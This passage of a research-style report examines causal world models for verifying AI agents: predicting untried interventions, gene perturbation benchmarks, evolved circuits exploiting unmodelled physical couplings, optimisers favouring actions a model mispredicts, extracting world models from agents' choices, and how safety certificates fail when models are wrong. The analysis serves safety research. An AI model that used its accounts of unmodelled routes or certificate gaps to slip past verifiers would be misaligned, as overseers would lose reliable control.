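- for each factor, the analyst has data on every combination of its switches, with all other switches off;
- the same outcomes are possible in every setting, tried or untried.

If 20 switches form a chain in which each shares a factor only with its neighbours, 40 experiments replace the 1,048,576 needed to test every setting. For more complicated patterns, a more general theorem reduces the question to a system of linear equations. Solving these shows whether any product of powers of the known distributions gives the wanted one. With three switches and a factor for every pair, for instance, the analyst needs all seven of the other settings to predict the eighth.

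None of this helps with the two valves if they share a factor, because the analyst then needs data with both open. The method also requires that the same outcomes be possible in every setting, which excludes a hazard that first occurs in the untried one. It can therefore estimate how much more frequent a known hazard becomes but cannot discover a new one.

The approach depends mostly on the claim that certain switches share no factor. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues say that an analyst can base this claim on knowledge of physical connections or learn it from data. But an analyst who learns it from data has to assume that an independence found in the tried settings also holds in the untried ones. Their tests used simulators fitted to biological data, because the original data sets had no joint interventions. Their methods did best when the simulator followed the factor model, and a method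 based on a causal graph did best when the simulator followed the graph. A general-purpose learner with no structural assumptions did surprisingly well on one of the two data sets.

### Pairs of genes

Real data on pairs of interventions exist for cells. In a study published in 2019, Thomas Norman and colleagues raised the activity of single genes and of pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) used a version of these data with 100 single genes and 124 pairs to test seven neural networks, five of them pre-trained on large collections of single-cell measurements. The networks learned from all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated the test with five random splits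 and scored the predictions on the 1,000 most active genes.

Every network had a substantially larger error than a rule that adds the two single effects and uses no data on pairs. The rule works well because most responses are close to additive. Of 124,000 responses, only 5,035, or about 4 per cent, departed from the sum by more than noise would explain. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) likewise suggests that near-additive effects explain the rule's success.

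The additive rule cannot predict interactions because it assumes there are none. The networks were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change from the untreated cells. They mostly predicted buffering, in which the joint effect is weaker than the sum of the separate effects. They rarely predicted synergy, in which it is stronger, and were seldom right when they did. A hazard that occurs only when two valves are both open is an extreme case of synergy. The additive rule had the lowest average error, yet it would predict that opening both valves is safe, so average error is a poor guide for a verifier.

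Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, report a network that does beat addition, on 111 pairs from a slightly larger version of the same data. They fitted it to single perturbations only, though they used 20 further pairs to decide which version to keep. To predict the effect of a pair, the network predicts how one gene changes a cell, then uses the altered cell as the starting point for the other gene. It does this in both orders and averages the results. This assumes that a gene acts on a cell altered by another gene as it would on any cell with the same profile.

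The improvement held for both the 36 pairs whose effects were closest to additive and the 36 furthest from additive. This is evidence that single interventions carry some information about joint ones when the system's response depends on its current state. However, the developers ran the comparison themselves, and a better average does not show how often the network would miss a rare, strong synergy.

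### New targets

An agent may also act on a variable that nobody has ever set from outside. The causal model still predicts the effect, because the truncated factorisation formula applies to any variable. The prediction depends on the usual conditions (no unmeasured confounding, varied logs and an act that matches the intervention in the model), and experiments on other variables may not test them.

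At the tank, suppose hot weather raises the load and also warms the tank directly. Let the weather W have variance 1/2 and let the load be W plus independent noise of the same variance. The true temperature equation is

T = 1.5D − A + W + noise,

where the noise has variance 3/4. Nobody logs the weather. A given load D then implies an average weather of 0.5D, so the logs show T = 2D − A with noise of variance 1, exactly as in the original model. The operators set the cooling according to the load alone, so the weight of −1 on cooling is correct. Engineers could randomise the cooling for years, and every result would agree with the original model.

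But the effect of the load is 1.5 degrees per unit, not 2. If a controller cuts the load by 2 units, the model predicts that the tank will cool by 4 degrees, but it will cool by only 3. The model has passed every test of the cooling, yet it is wrong about the first action on the load. The engineers could have found the error by logging the weather or by varying the load themselves.

The factor models of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues cannot predict the effect of acting on a new target. Their theorem requires assigning a power to each tried setting. For each switch, the powers of the settings that have it in the wanted position must add up to 1. If nobody has ever turned a switch on, no tried setting has it on, so the sum is 0. A causal graph avoids this limit by assuming that the new act replaces the variable's mechanism with a known value. An act with unknown effects on the mechanism, such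 as a new drug, has to be tried at least once.

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* presented GEARS, a network that predicts the effect of perturbing genes that were never perturbed in the training data. On two screens, of 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, GEARS outperformed another network and two simple baselines. One baseline predicted no change, and the other passed effects linearly along an inferred gene network. Neither predicted the average response to the perturbations in the training data.

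That average is hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested GEARS and other networks on unseen single genes in three data sets, and none consistently did better than predicting the average response for every gene. *Systema* found that simple averages performed comparably to established methods across ten data sets. One reason is that many perturbations set off the same general response, which Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) describe in *How Far Can Linear Go?* as a stress response with slower growth. A predictor can thus score well without any information about the particular target, which would be a serious weakness in a world model.

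In the tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model consistently beat all the other approaches when it represented each gene by the effects of perturbing it in a separate experiment. In two of the three tests, that experiment used a different cell line. The target was then no longer wholly new, since biologists had already perturbed the same gene elsewhere. Representations that networks had learned from large collections of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit over random ones. These results favour interventional data more than those from CausalBench did, although the tasks differ, since CausalBench tested how well methods recover a network and not how well they predict responses.

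Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove perturbations that may have failed to work. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several newer benchmarks found measures on which pre-trained networks do better, and describes the question as open. The useful measure for a verifier is the largest error on a safety-relevant outcome, which none of these comparisons was designed to find.

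### New routes of effect

The most troublesome kind of novel action is one that has its effect through a path missing from the model. Two cases come from evolvable hardware, a field that uses evolutionary search to design electronic circuits. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used such a search to find a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The search loaded each candidate onto a physical reprogrammable chip, measured how well it worked, and bred the next generation from the better ones.

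The resulting circuit worked without a clock, which a designer would normally have used. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them at a constant value. The circuit apparently relied on physical interactions between cells that digital designers deliberately ignore. When Thompson loaded the same design into another part of the chip, its performance fell.

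In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One of the evolved circuits produced a suitable signal by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them, with parts of the circuit board acting as the aerial.

The designers' causal graphs lacked an arrow from the unconnected cells to the output and another from the neighbouring computers to the circuit. An engineer relying on those graphs would have predicted that freezing the cells or switching off the computers would make no difference. No mechanism had broken, and adding the missing arrows would have corrected the models. But an engineer can test for an arrow only after thinking of it or happening to measure the variable it points to.

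### Whether search makes unmodelled routes likelier

Suppose that one candidate design in 1,000 uses a coupling missing from the model, and that these candidates score higher than all the others. A design picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of them. A search that tries 1,000 random designs and keeps the best has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and a search that tries 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. Engineers could therefore reasonably neglect such a coupling in a design chosen for other reasons, but an optimised design may be almost certain to use it.

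The argument depends on the coupling raising the score, because a search does not favour a coupling that makes no difference and tends to eliminate one that lowers the score. The search must also run where the coupling exists. Thompson's search measured a physical chip, so it could use anything the chip did. A planner that searches inside a world model gets no reward for a route that the model omits, and would use one only by accident. An agent trained by trial and error on a real plant can be rewarded for using such a route, as Thompson's search was, and so can an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

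*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a planner searches inside a model, optimisation can also favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would all lead to the same temperature, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. A plan picked at random is as likely to turn out cooler than predicted as hotter, but the plan with the lowest predicted temperature turns out, on average, 2.5 degrees hotter than predicted.

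The saturating tank is worse, because all the errors are in the same direction. A planner told to cool the tank as far as possible will choose the highest available setting, where the old equation is most wrong. A model's average error on the logs therefore understates its error on the plans an optimiser selects with it. Designers can penalise plans that stray far from the data, though this also discourages useful new ones.

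### What physical law can rule out

Physical law limits every route of effect, including routes nobody has thought of. If the tank holds 1,000 litres of water and its heater delivers at most 10 kilowatts, conservation of energy means the water cannot warm by more than about 8.6 degrees an hour, whatever the controller does to the pump or valves. This is why Haavelmo counted the laws of thermodynamics as highly autonomous. A verifier can use the limit without knowing the temperature equation, and the saturating coolant does not affect it.

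The figure of 8.6 degrees depends on the heater being the only source of energy. A chemical reaction in the water, a pipe from a hotter vessel or a fire in the room could each heat the water past that figure without violating any physical law. The engineer has to list the possible sources of energy, and the list is a claim about this particular tank. The list is still much shorter than a list of everything the controller might do, and an inspector can check it by following the pipes and cables.

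The evolved circuits also obeyed physical law, and electromagnetic theory covers the couplings they used. Their designers' models left those couplings out so that people could reason about the circuits, and a model that included every coupling would usually be too large for a verifier. Physical law therefore helps most when a few conserved quantities bound the outcome directly, as energy bounds the temperature of the tank. It helps much less when the specification forbids an agent from deceiving a customer or entering a supplier's computer, because both acts need very little energy and can be carried out through ordinary communication channels.

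## Whether trained agents hold causal models, and whether causal structure makes agents safer

So far the engineers have had to build the world model themselves, from logs, experiments and knowledge of the plant. But an agent that copes well whenever its surroundings change may already contain a model of how they work, and a verifier could try to extract it. Developers could also build causal structure into an agent from the start, in the hope that it will foresee the harm its actions would do.

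Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" so loosely that even a policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, can count as containing one. Several theorems make this idea exact by giving conditions under which the model can be calculated from the policy alone.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem as proof that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem shows much less, since the supposed model could be trivial. They prove a more definite result about agents that stay competent when their surroundings change.

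The paper proves three theorems about an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. An intervention may set any environment variable to a fixed value, shift it by a constant, or choose at random between such changes, and the agent knows which intervention has occurred.

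- Theorem 1: if the agent decides optimally under every such intervention, then in almost every environment its decisions determine the causal graph and all the mechanisms of the variables that influence the score.
- Theorem 2: if the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack weak arrows but contains no false ones.
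- Theorem 3: conversely, anyone who has the causal model, with all common causes included, can work out the best decision after any soft intervention, for any score that depends on the model's variables. An approximate model gives decisions whose regret is proportional to its error.

An invented example shows how the proof works. A monitor watches a tank and decides whether to raise an alert. The alert does not affect the tank. Raising it scores 3 points more than silence if the tank is overheating and 1 point less if it is not, so the monitor should raise an alert whenever the probability of overheating exceeds 1/4. An engineer wants to know the probability p that the tank overheats at high load, but the monitor never reports p.

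The engineer tells the monitor that somebody will set the load high with probability q, and will otherwise hold the tank at a safe temperature. The probability of overheating is then qp, where p is the probability of overheating at the chosen load. If the monitor starts to raise alerts when q passes 0.5, then 0.5p = 1/4, so p = 0.5 at high load. When the engineer repeats the test with a low load, the monitor may stay silent even when q is 1, which means p is at most 1/4. To find its value, the engineer replaces the safe temperature with a forced overheating, so that the probability becomes qp + (1 − q). If the monitor falls silent when q passes 5/6, then p = 0.1 at low load. The engineer can therefore conclude from the alerts alone that the load affects overheating, because p differs between the two loads.

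The estimate is less precise if the monitor has some regret. If it may lose up to 0.1 points, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the estimate of p at high load would lie between 0.45 and 0.56. The general proof applies the same procedure to one variable at a time, starting with the variables that affect the score directly and working back through their causes.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they allowed a regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference in score between the two decisions, the method found the right direction of causation in about 90 per cent of cases, while guessing would be right in half. They made the agents without training them, by calculating the best decision from the true model and letting the agent choose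 at random whenever the worse decision was within the bound. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method, but not whether training produces agents that meet the theorems' conditions.

### What the theorems leave out

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the score. The assumption holds for forecasts, diagnoses and alerts, but not for a controller that sets the tank's cooling. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such agents because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

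The method also requires knowing the agent's score, and it recovers a model of only the variables that influence that score. A monitor scored on catching overheating may contain no information about how the plant's waste water affects a river. If the safety specification includes the river, the verifier needs another source for that part of the world model.

The result for "almost every environment" has an important exception. An environment and score drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of being exceptions, but engineers don't choose scores at random. Suppose a monitor forecasts the temperature and loses points in proportion to the square of its error. Its best forecast is the mean, so its forecasts show how an intervention changes the mean but not how it changes the spread. Holding the tank's cooling at −2 gives a mean temperature of 2 degrees. The variance is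 5, so the chance of exceeding 4 degrees is 19 per cent. With a variance of 1 the chance would be about 2 per cent, but the forecast would be the same. Richens and Everitt describe a similar case, in which a variable changes only the variance of an outcome, as finely tuned, but squared error is one of the most common training objectives.

The theorems also limit what training can achieve. An agent's decisions depend on its training data and the assumptions built into its training, so if the decisions determine the causal model, the data and assumptions together must determine it too. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on records from a single site. To stay accurate after any shift in the features or the labels, it would have to reflect whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, and the records alone generally cannot show which is true.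 Likewise, in the plant with two valves, no training procedure can use tests of one valve at a time to guarantee good decisions about opening both.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states. The agent can observe all of them and can eventually reach any state from any other. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

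Suppose that restarting a stalled pump works with probability 0.3. An engineer gives an agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Its first press commits it either to a green button and at most k successes in 100 restarts, or to a red button and more than k successes. An agent that always takes the likelier option presses red when k is 29 and green when k is 30, because the chance of at most k successes rises above one half between those values. From this switch, the engineer can infer that a restart works about 30 per cent of the time.

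For an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals of up to n steps, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows for any δ below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at the same n and δ allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times P. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of P, the agent would have to be competent at goals of about 222,000 steps. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with some failures or a limited horizon need not learn some improbable transitions. This is a serious gap for a verifier because many safety specifications concern such transitions.

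They also prove that even an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent's goals concern only the next state. In an experiment, they trained agents on increasingly long records from a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then extracted a model from each agent. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The average error in the extracted models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals, which suggests that the method can work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in small systems.

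The recovered model gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but may not give those of other interventions. Suppose the state is a load and a temperature recorded at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly if its policy reflects how the next load and temperature depend on the current ones and the action. These transition probabilities generally do not determine whether the load causes the temperature within that moment or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. A verifier would need that extra knowledge to use the model to predict what happens when somebody else cuts the load.

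### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to environments they only partly observe. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the green and red buttons would achieve the goal at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would carry no information about the pump.

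Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough when the agent does not randomise. The engineer asks it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, then the probability of success, p, satisfies p ≤ (1 − p)³, so p is at most 0.318. If it prefers one success to four failures in a row, then p ≥ (1 − p)⁴, so p is at least 0.276. Together, these choices place the pump's probability of 0.3 within a range about 0.04 wide. With these goals, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound.

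The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, which the agent may be unable to observe. In the proof, an optimal agent chooses its first action to match the likelier option, then acts at random until the required transitions have occurred. It may achieve the goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

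### What a verifier can do with an extracted model

Agents may become capable in domains that people cannot yet model, which is a problem for the guaranteed-safety approach of Dalrymple and colleagues. Richens and colleagues propose extracting a model from the agent as a remedy. The extracted model would improve as the agent became more capable. The method needs only the agent's choices, so an auditor could apply it to a system whose internal workings the developer keeps private.

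The guarantee depends on the agent's competence, and the verifier does not know how competent the agent is under novel actions. For example, an agent may learn the old equation, T = 2D − A + N_T, from the logs of the tank whose cooling stops working above 4. When asked to choose between goals that involve a cooling of 8, it will choose as if the temperature fell by 8 degrees, and the extracted model will contain the same error. To learn that the agent's regret is large there, the verifier has to try a cooling of 8 or already have a correct model of its effect.

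Richens and colleagues partly address this difficulty by showing that if an agent plans nearly optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, even if it is false. The recovered model describes what the agent expects, which may not be what will happen. An auditor could still compare it with the engineers' model and run experiments where the two disagree. But agreement would be weak evidence that either model is correct if the agent and the engineers had learned from the same logs.

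The theorems also prove only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. An agent may also know more than its choices reveal if it plans badly. Researchers who can inspect a network therefore look for the model inside it with probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity such as a board position from the network's internal activity. In a 2022 experiment that Richens and Everitt discuss, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This worked even for positions outside the training distribution, which is evidence that the network used the representation.

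### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Other experiments found networks that predicted well without a coherent model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, some running in physically impossible directions. Vafa reported that forcing detours by closing 1 per cent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

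Networks trained on random routes formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones. This fits the requirement that logs contain varied actions, since a driver who always takes the shortest route provides little evidence about other streets.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well also learns related tasks as the true model would imply. They trained a network to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately, and then trained it further on a small amount of data to output the force on each planet. The forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and formulas fitted to them differed between samples of solar systems. In Othello, a network trained further to output the board often gave a wrong position that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. It had kept what it needed to predict the next move but lost other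 facts about the board.

These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern agents that stay competent under a wide range of changes. The taxi network was not such an agent, since it failed when a few streets closed. But the experiments show that accuracy on ordinary data is poor evidence that the theorems apply. Both groups mainly studied networks trained on a single kind of data, so their results do not establish how well today's large models represent the world. To find out, a developer would have to run similar tests on the system in question, with changes like those it will meet in use.

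### Planning with one mechanism per variable

The developer can also avoid extraction by giving the agent an explicit causal model. *Outcome-Aware Agents*, an October 2026 preprint by Mallesh Madapathi, tests whether this makes a planner safer when the planner discards actions with unsafe predicted outcomes. The experiment uses seven random systems with known equations, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each model is trained on 10,000 steps. In about half of them, the experiment sets one randomly chosen variable to a value between −1.5 and 1.5.

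The safety condition always concerns the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner has to predict how an action's effects spread through the system over three steps. The planner has 300 trials per system, and in each it chooses one of six actions or declines to act. In a quarter of the trials, none of the six actions is safe.

The causal model has a small neural network for each observed variable and learns which variables feed into which. The preprint compares it with three networks of a more conventional kind, which predict the whole state at once. It scores each planner by its excess violations. A score of 0 matches an oracle that simulates the true equations without noise, and a score of 1 matches a planner that predicts no change.

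| Model used for planning | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model over observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The same, given the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best conventional network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal model over learned hidden variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

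The most relevant comparison for a verifier is when the action sets two variables at once, because this never happened in training. In that case, the causal model had fewer violations than each conventional network in at least 13 of 15 paired runs on the smaller systems. When the action set only one variable, it beat the best of them in only 8 of 15, so the difference in violations (0.25 versus 0.31) could be chance. The causal model also predicted the next three steps more accurately in all 396 paired comparisons. It recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs on the smaller systems and missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows on the larger ones.

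The scores for the conventional networks include the routine that overwrites the variables an action sets. All three networks did worse without it, two of them by 0.09 to 0.11 excess violations on the smaller systems. Much of their disadvantage therefore came from handling actions wrongly. A developer who knows which variables each action sets can correct this without a causal graph. The explicit intervention rule added little to the causal model. When the model's networks had to learn what happens to a variable that an action sets, its score worsened only from 0.25 to 0.26. Removing the penalty that encourages a sparse graph worsened it to 0.30.

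The causal model in the last row of the table learns its own hidden variables, which are not the ones the agent acts on. It treats an action on the third observed variable as an intervention on the third hidden one, although nothing in the training makes the two correspond. Its single-step prediction error was close to that of the conventional networks, but it planned worse than all of them. On the smaller systems, whose true graphs had 8 to 15 arrows, its learned graphs had about eight errors each. The overwriting routine cut the model's score from 0.68 to 0.34, which confirms that much of the problem was how the model interpreted interventions.

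The results changed with data that show how the same step would have turned out under a different action. With such data, a version of the hidden-variable model without the sparsity penalty scored 0.20 on the smaller systems, lower than any other model when the action set one variable. The author did not run this version on the larger systems. Like Resani and Shi's method, this approach needs a simulator that can repeat a step with the same noise.

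### How far the planner is from safe

None of these planners would satisfy a demanding safety case. When the action set one variable, the average rate of safety violations across the five smaller systems was about 14 per cent for the planner with the causal model, 15 per cent for the best conventional network, 9 per cent for the oracle and 33 per cent for a planner that ignored the effects of its actions. The oracle fails because it starts from a noisy observation and ignores later noise. A planner that allowed for uncertainty and kept a margin from the limit might do better than any of them, but the preprint does not test one.

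Knowing the true graph hardly helped on the smaller systems because the causal model had already found it. The remaining errors there came from fitting the mechanisms to noisy data and starting from noisy observations. So a verifier who has confirmed every arrow in a model still needs bounds on the error of each equation.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* also withdraws a much larger claim. An earlier version reported that the causal model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a conventional network, 0.5 per cent against 18 per cent, in a single system of 10 variables. When the author reran the experiment, the model learned a graph with no arrows in every run. That version had reported eight errors in the graph as a sign of accuracy, but the true graph had eight arrows and the model had missed them all.

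The old task did not require a causal graph. Every candidate action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that the variable would take the value it was set to. The unsafe values lay between 1.6 and 2.5, outside the range in the training data, and the conventional network failed to extrapolate to them. When the author moved the unsafe values inside the range, the network's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent. The apparent benefit of causal structure came from testing on values outside the training range, and the more careful experiment found a much smaller benefit. A safety case that credits a model's causal structure should therefore check that the model has learned some structure and that the test depends on it.

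The corrected results come from small simulated systems that suit the causal model well. The simulated equations belong to the class that the model assumes, the observations are noisy copies of the true variables, and the target of every action is known. The figures for 20 variables come from two systems. The preprint does not test any language model. The author released the code and the results for every run.

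### A second experiment, with conditions that change the graph

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues provided a partly independent test with an agent that learns several causal graphs and when each applies. In the easiest version of the chemistry task mentioned earlier, with one type of graph, the agent predicted unfamiliar states with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 29 per cent for two networks that learn no causal graph. It also earned an average reward of 13.8, against about 7 for those networks. The next-best agent, which also learns several graphs, earned 11.2, and the gap was again within the spread between runs.

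These results support the preprint's finding that structure over the right variables helps in unfamiliar conditions. They give less support to the idea that an agent must run its own experiments to find that structure. When Zhao and colleagues removed the step that checks suspected arrows by intervening, accuracy in the easiest version fell from 63 to 48 per cent with one type of graph, but only from 52 to 50 per cent with the other. They measured prediction and reward, but a planner can improve on both and still choose the rare action that a safety specification forbids.

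These simulations also came with the true variables and the exact target of each action. Nobody could supply these in the gene-network tests of CausalBench, where causal methods had no advantage.

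## What a proof relative to a causal model guarantees

The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* simulates a single course of events for each candidate action. A verifier has to cover every course of events the model permits and compute a probability. With an SCM, the verifier replaces the action's mechanism with the agent's policy, keeps the other mechanisms, and adds up the probabilities of all outcomes the specification forbids.

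### Putting the agent into the model

Let the specification for the tank be that T should not exceed 3, and let π(a | d) be the probability that the agent chooses cooling a at load d. The chance of a violation is then

P(T > 3) = Σ P(d) · π(a | d) · P(T > 3 | a, d),

where the sum runs over all loads and coolings and becomes an integral when they are continuous. If the operators run the tank, with A = D + N_A, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. If the automatic controller takes over, with A = 2D + N_A, it is about 0.47 per cent. The two calculations differ only in π, so modularity lets the verifier assess a controller that has never run. For an agent that acts many times, the verifier multiplies the factors for all the steps, with the state after each step feeding into the next.

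The verifier then repeats the calculation for every other model that the engineers cannot rule out. Suppose they suspect a blockage that halves the effect of cooling, which would raise the controller's risk to about 1.9 per cent. The verifier can report this worst case, as with the models that pass invariant causal prediction. Alternatively, the verifier can put the chance of a blockage at 10 per cent and report the weighted average risk, 0.61 per cent, but that figure is only as reliable as the 10 per cent guess.

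Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Their safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The guarantee therefore applies to the policy only relative to that world model.

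If the policy is a neural network too large to analyse, the verifier can check each proposed output before it takes effect, as Dalrymple and colleagues also envisage. This requires no knowledge of how the network chose the output. But the verifier still has to look ahead, because an action that is harmless now may lead to a state from which every further action breaks the specification.

### Six levels of world model

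The table sets out the six levels in the ranking of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues, with invented examples from the tank.

| Level | World model | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained on logs |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network that predicts the temperature |
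| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models they have proposed | A program that writes many SCMs and weights them by the logs |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | T = 2D − A + N_T, after review by the plant's engineers |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A limit on heating that follows from conservation of energy |
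| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the controller's code never commands a cooling above 4 |

An SCM usually belongs at level 2 or 3. At level 3, experts can check each arrow and equation, and the class of interventions for which the model is meant to hold. A level 4 model must allow every next state that physical law permits, including a saturating coolant and a burst pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues call level 4 very ambitious because building and checking such models takes immense computation. They expect a single system to mix levels, with stronger models for its sensors than for the people around it.

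Verifiers have a separate scale, from 0 to 10. The highest level requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read. The tank calculation is simple enough to qualify. A level 10 verifier can therefore work from a level 3 model, and the quality of the proof does not correct errors in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations, and that Bayesian inference over world models solves this problem in theory. This method gives each model a starting probability and updates that probability as data arrive. Exact inference usually takes too much computation, but several approximations are improving. Even exact inference cannot distinguish between models that predict the same results for every test performed. In the plant with two valves, suppose the engineers initially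 give the linked model, in which opening both valves causes the hazard, a probability of 1 per cent. Both models predict the same result for every test of one valve, so after any number of such tests the probability is still 1 per cent. The reported risk of opening both valves is therefore still the engineers' original guess.

### How small errors add up

A model that is slightly wrong can still support a useful proof if the verifier knows how wrong it is. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose the agent acts for H steps, its policy runs in the world exactly as it does in the model, and each of the n other mechanisms is within total variation distance e of its counterpart in the model for every input that could occur. An argument that runs the model and the world side by side then gives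 a bound, in terms of n, e and H, on how much the probability of any event can differ between them.

1. If two distributions are within distance e, it is possible to draw a value from each so that the two values are the same with probability at least 1 − e.
2. Start the model and the world in the same state, and draw the output of every mechanism in this paired way. As long as all earlier draws have matched, the next mechanism receives the same inputs in both, so its outputs differ with probability at most e.
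3. There are n · H draws, so the chance that the model and the world ever differ is at most nHe.
4. If they never differ, the specification holds in both or fails in both.

Therefore

P(violation in the world) ≤ P(violation in the model) + nHe.

With 20 mechanisms, 100 steps and e = 0.00001, the extra term is 0.02, so a proof that the model never breaks the specification would guarantee a risk of at most 2 per cent in the world. This bound is nearly tight. If each mechanism had an independent chance e at each step of causing a hazard that the model omits, the risk would be 1 − (1 − e)^(nH), which is 1.98 per cent here.

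Dalrymple and colleagues give a shorter version in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should satisfy it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 20 · 0.00001 = 0.0002 and 100 steps, this gives 98.02 per cent, so the two arguments agree. The side-by-side argument also defines what it means for a model to be wrong with a certain probability at a step, which the footnote does not explain. It shows that ε must bound the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error.

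The bound requires independent noise terms, because a hidden common cause could link the errors of two mechanisms in a way that can't be detected by examining each mechanism separately. It also assumes that any difference between the model and the real system could cause a failure. If the temperature equation were wrong by a harmless thousandth of a degree, the distance would be about 0.0004, and 100 steps would add 0.04 to the bound. Engineers who know that the equation is never off by more than half a degree can get a better guarantee by verifying the tank against a limit of 2.5 instead of 3.

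### A valid certificate for an overheating tank

Now suppose the tank's coolant saturates at 4, but the verifier still uses T = 2D − A + N_T. A controller proposes raising the load to 4 and the cooling to 8. The engineers have confirmed that the load heats the tank by two degrees per unit up to a load of 4. In the model, the temperature after do(D = 4, A = 8) has mean 2 · 4 − 8 = 0 and variance 1, so the chance of exceeding 3 is 0.135 per cent. In the tank, the mean is 8 − 4 = 4, so the chance is 84 per cent.

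Every step of the proof is correct, and so is the error bound. But at a cooling of 8, the distance between the true mechanism and the model's is 0.95, so the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most 96 per cent. A verifier who knew that distance would refuse the certificate.

Averaged over the operators' logs, which rarely include a cooling above 4, the distance is much smaller, about 0.00003. An engineer who used this average as e would believe that the temperature equation adds almost nothing to the risk. But the bound requires the distance at the inputs the agent will produce, and without data at those inputs, any figure for it has to come from assumptions.

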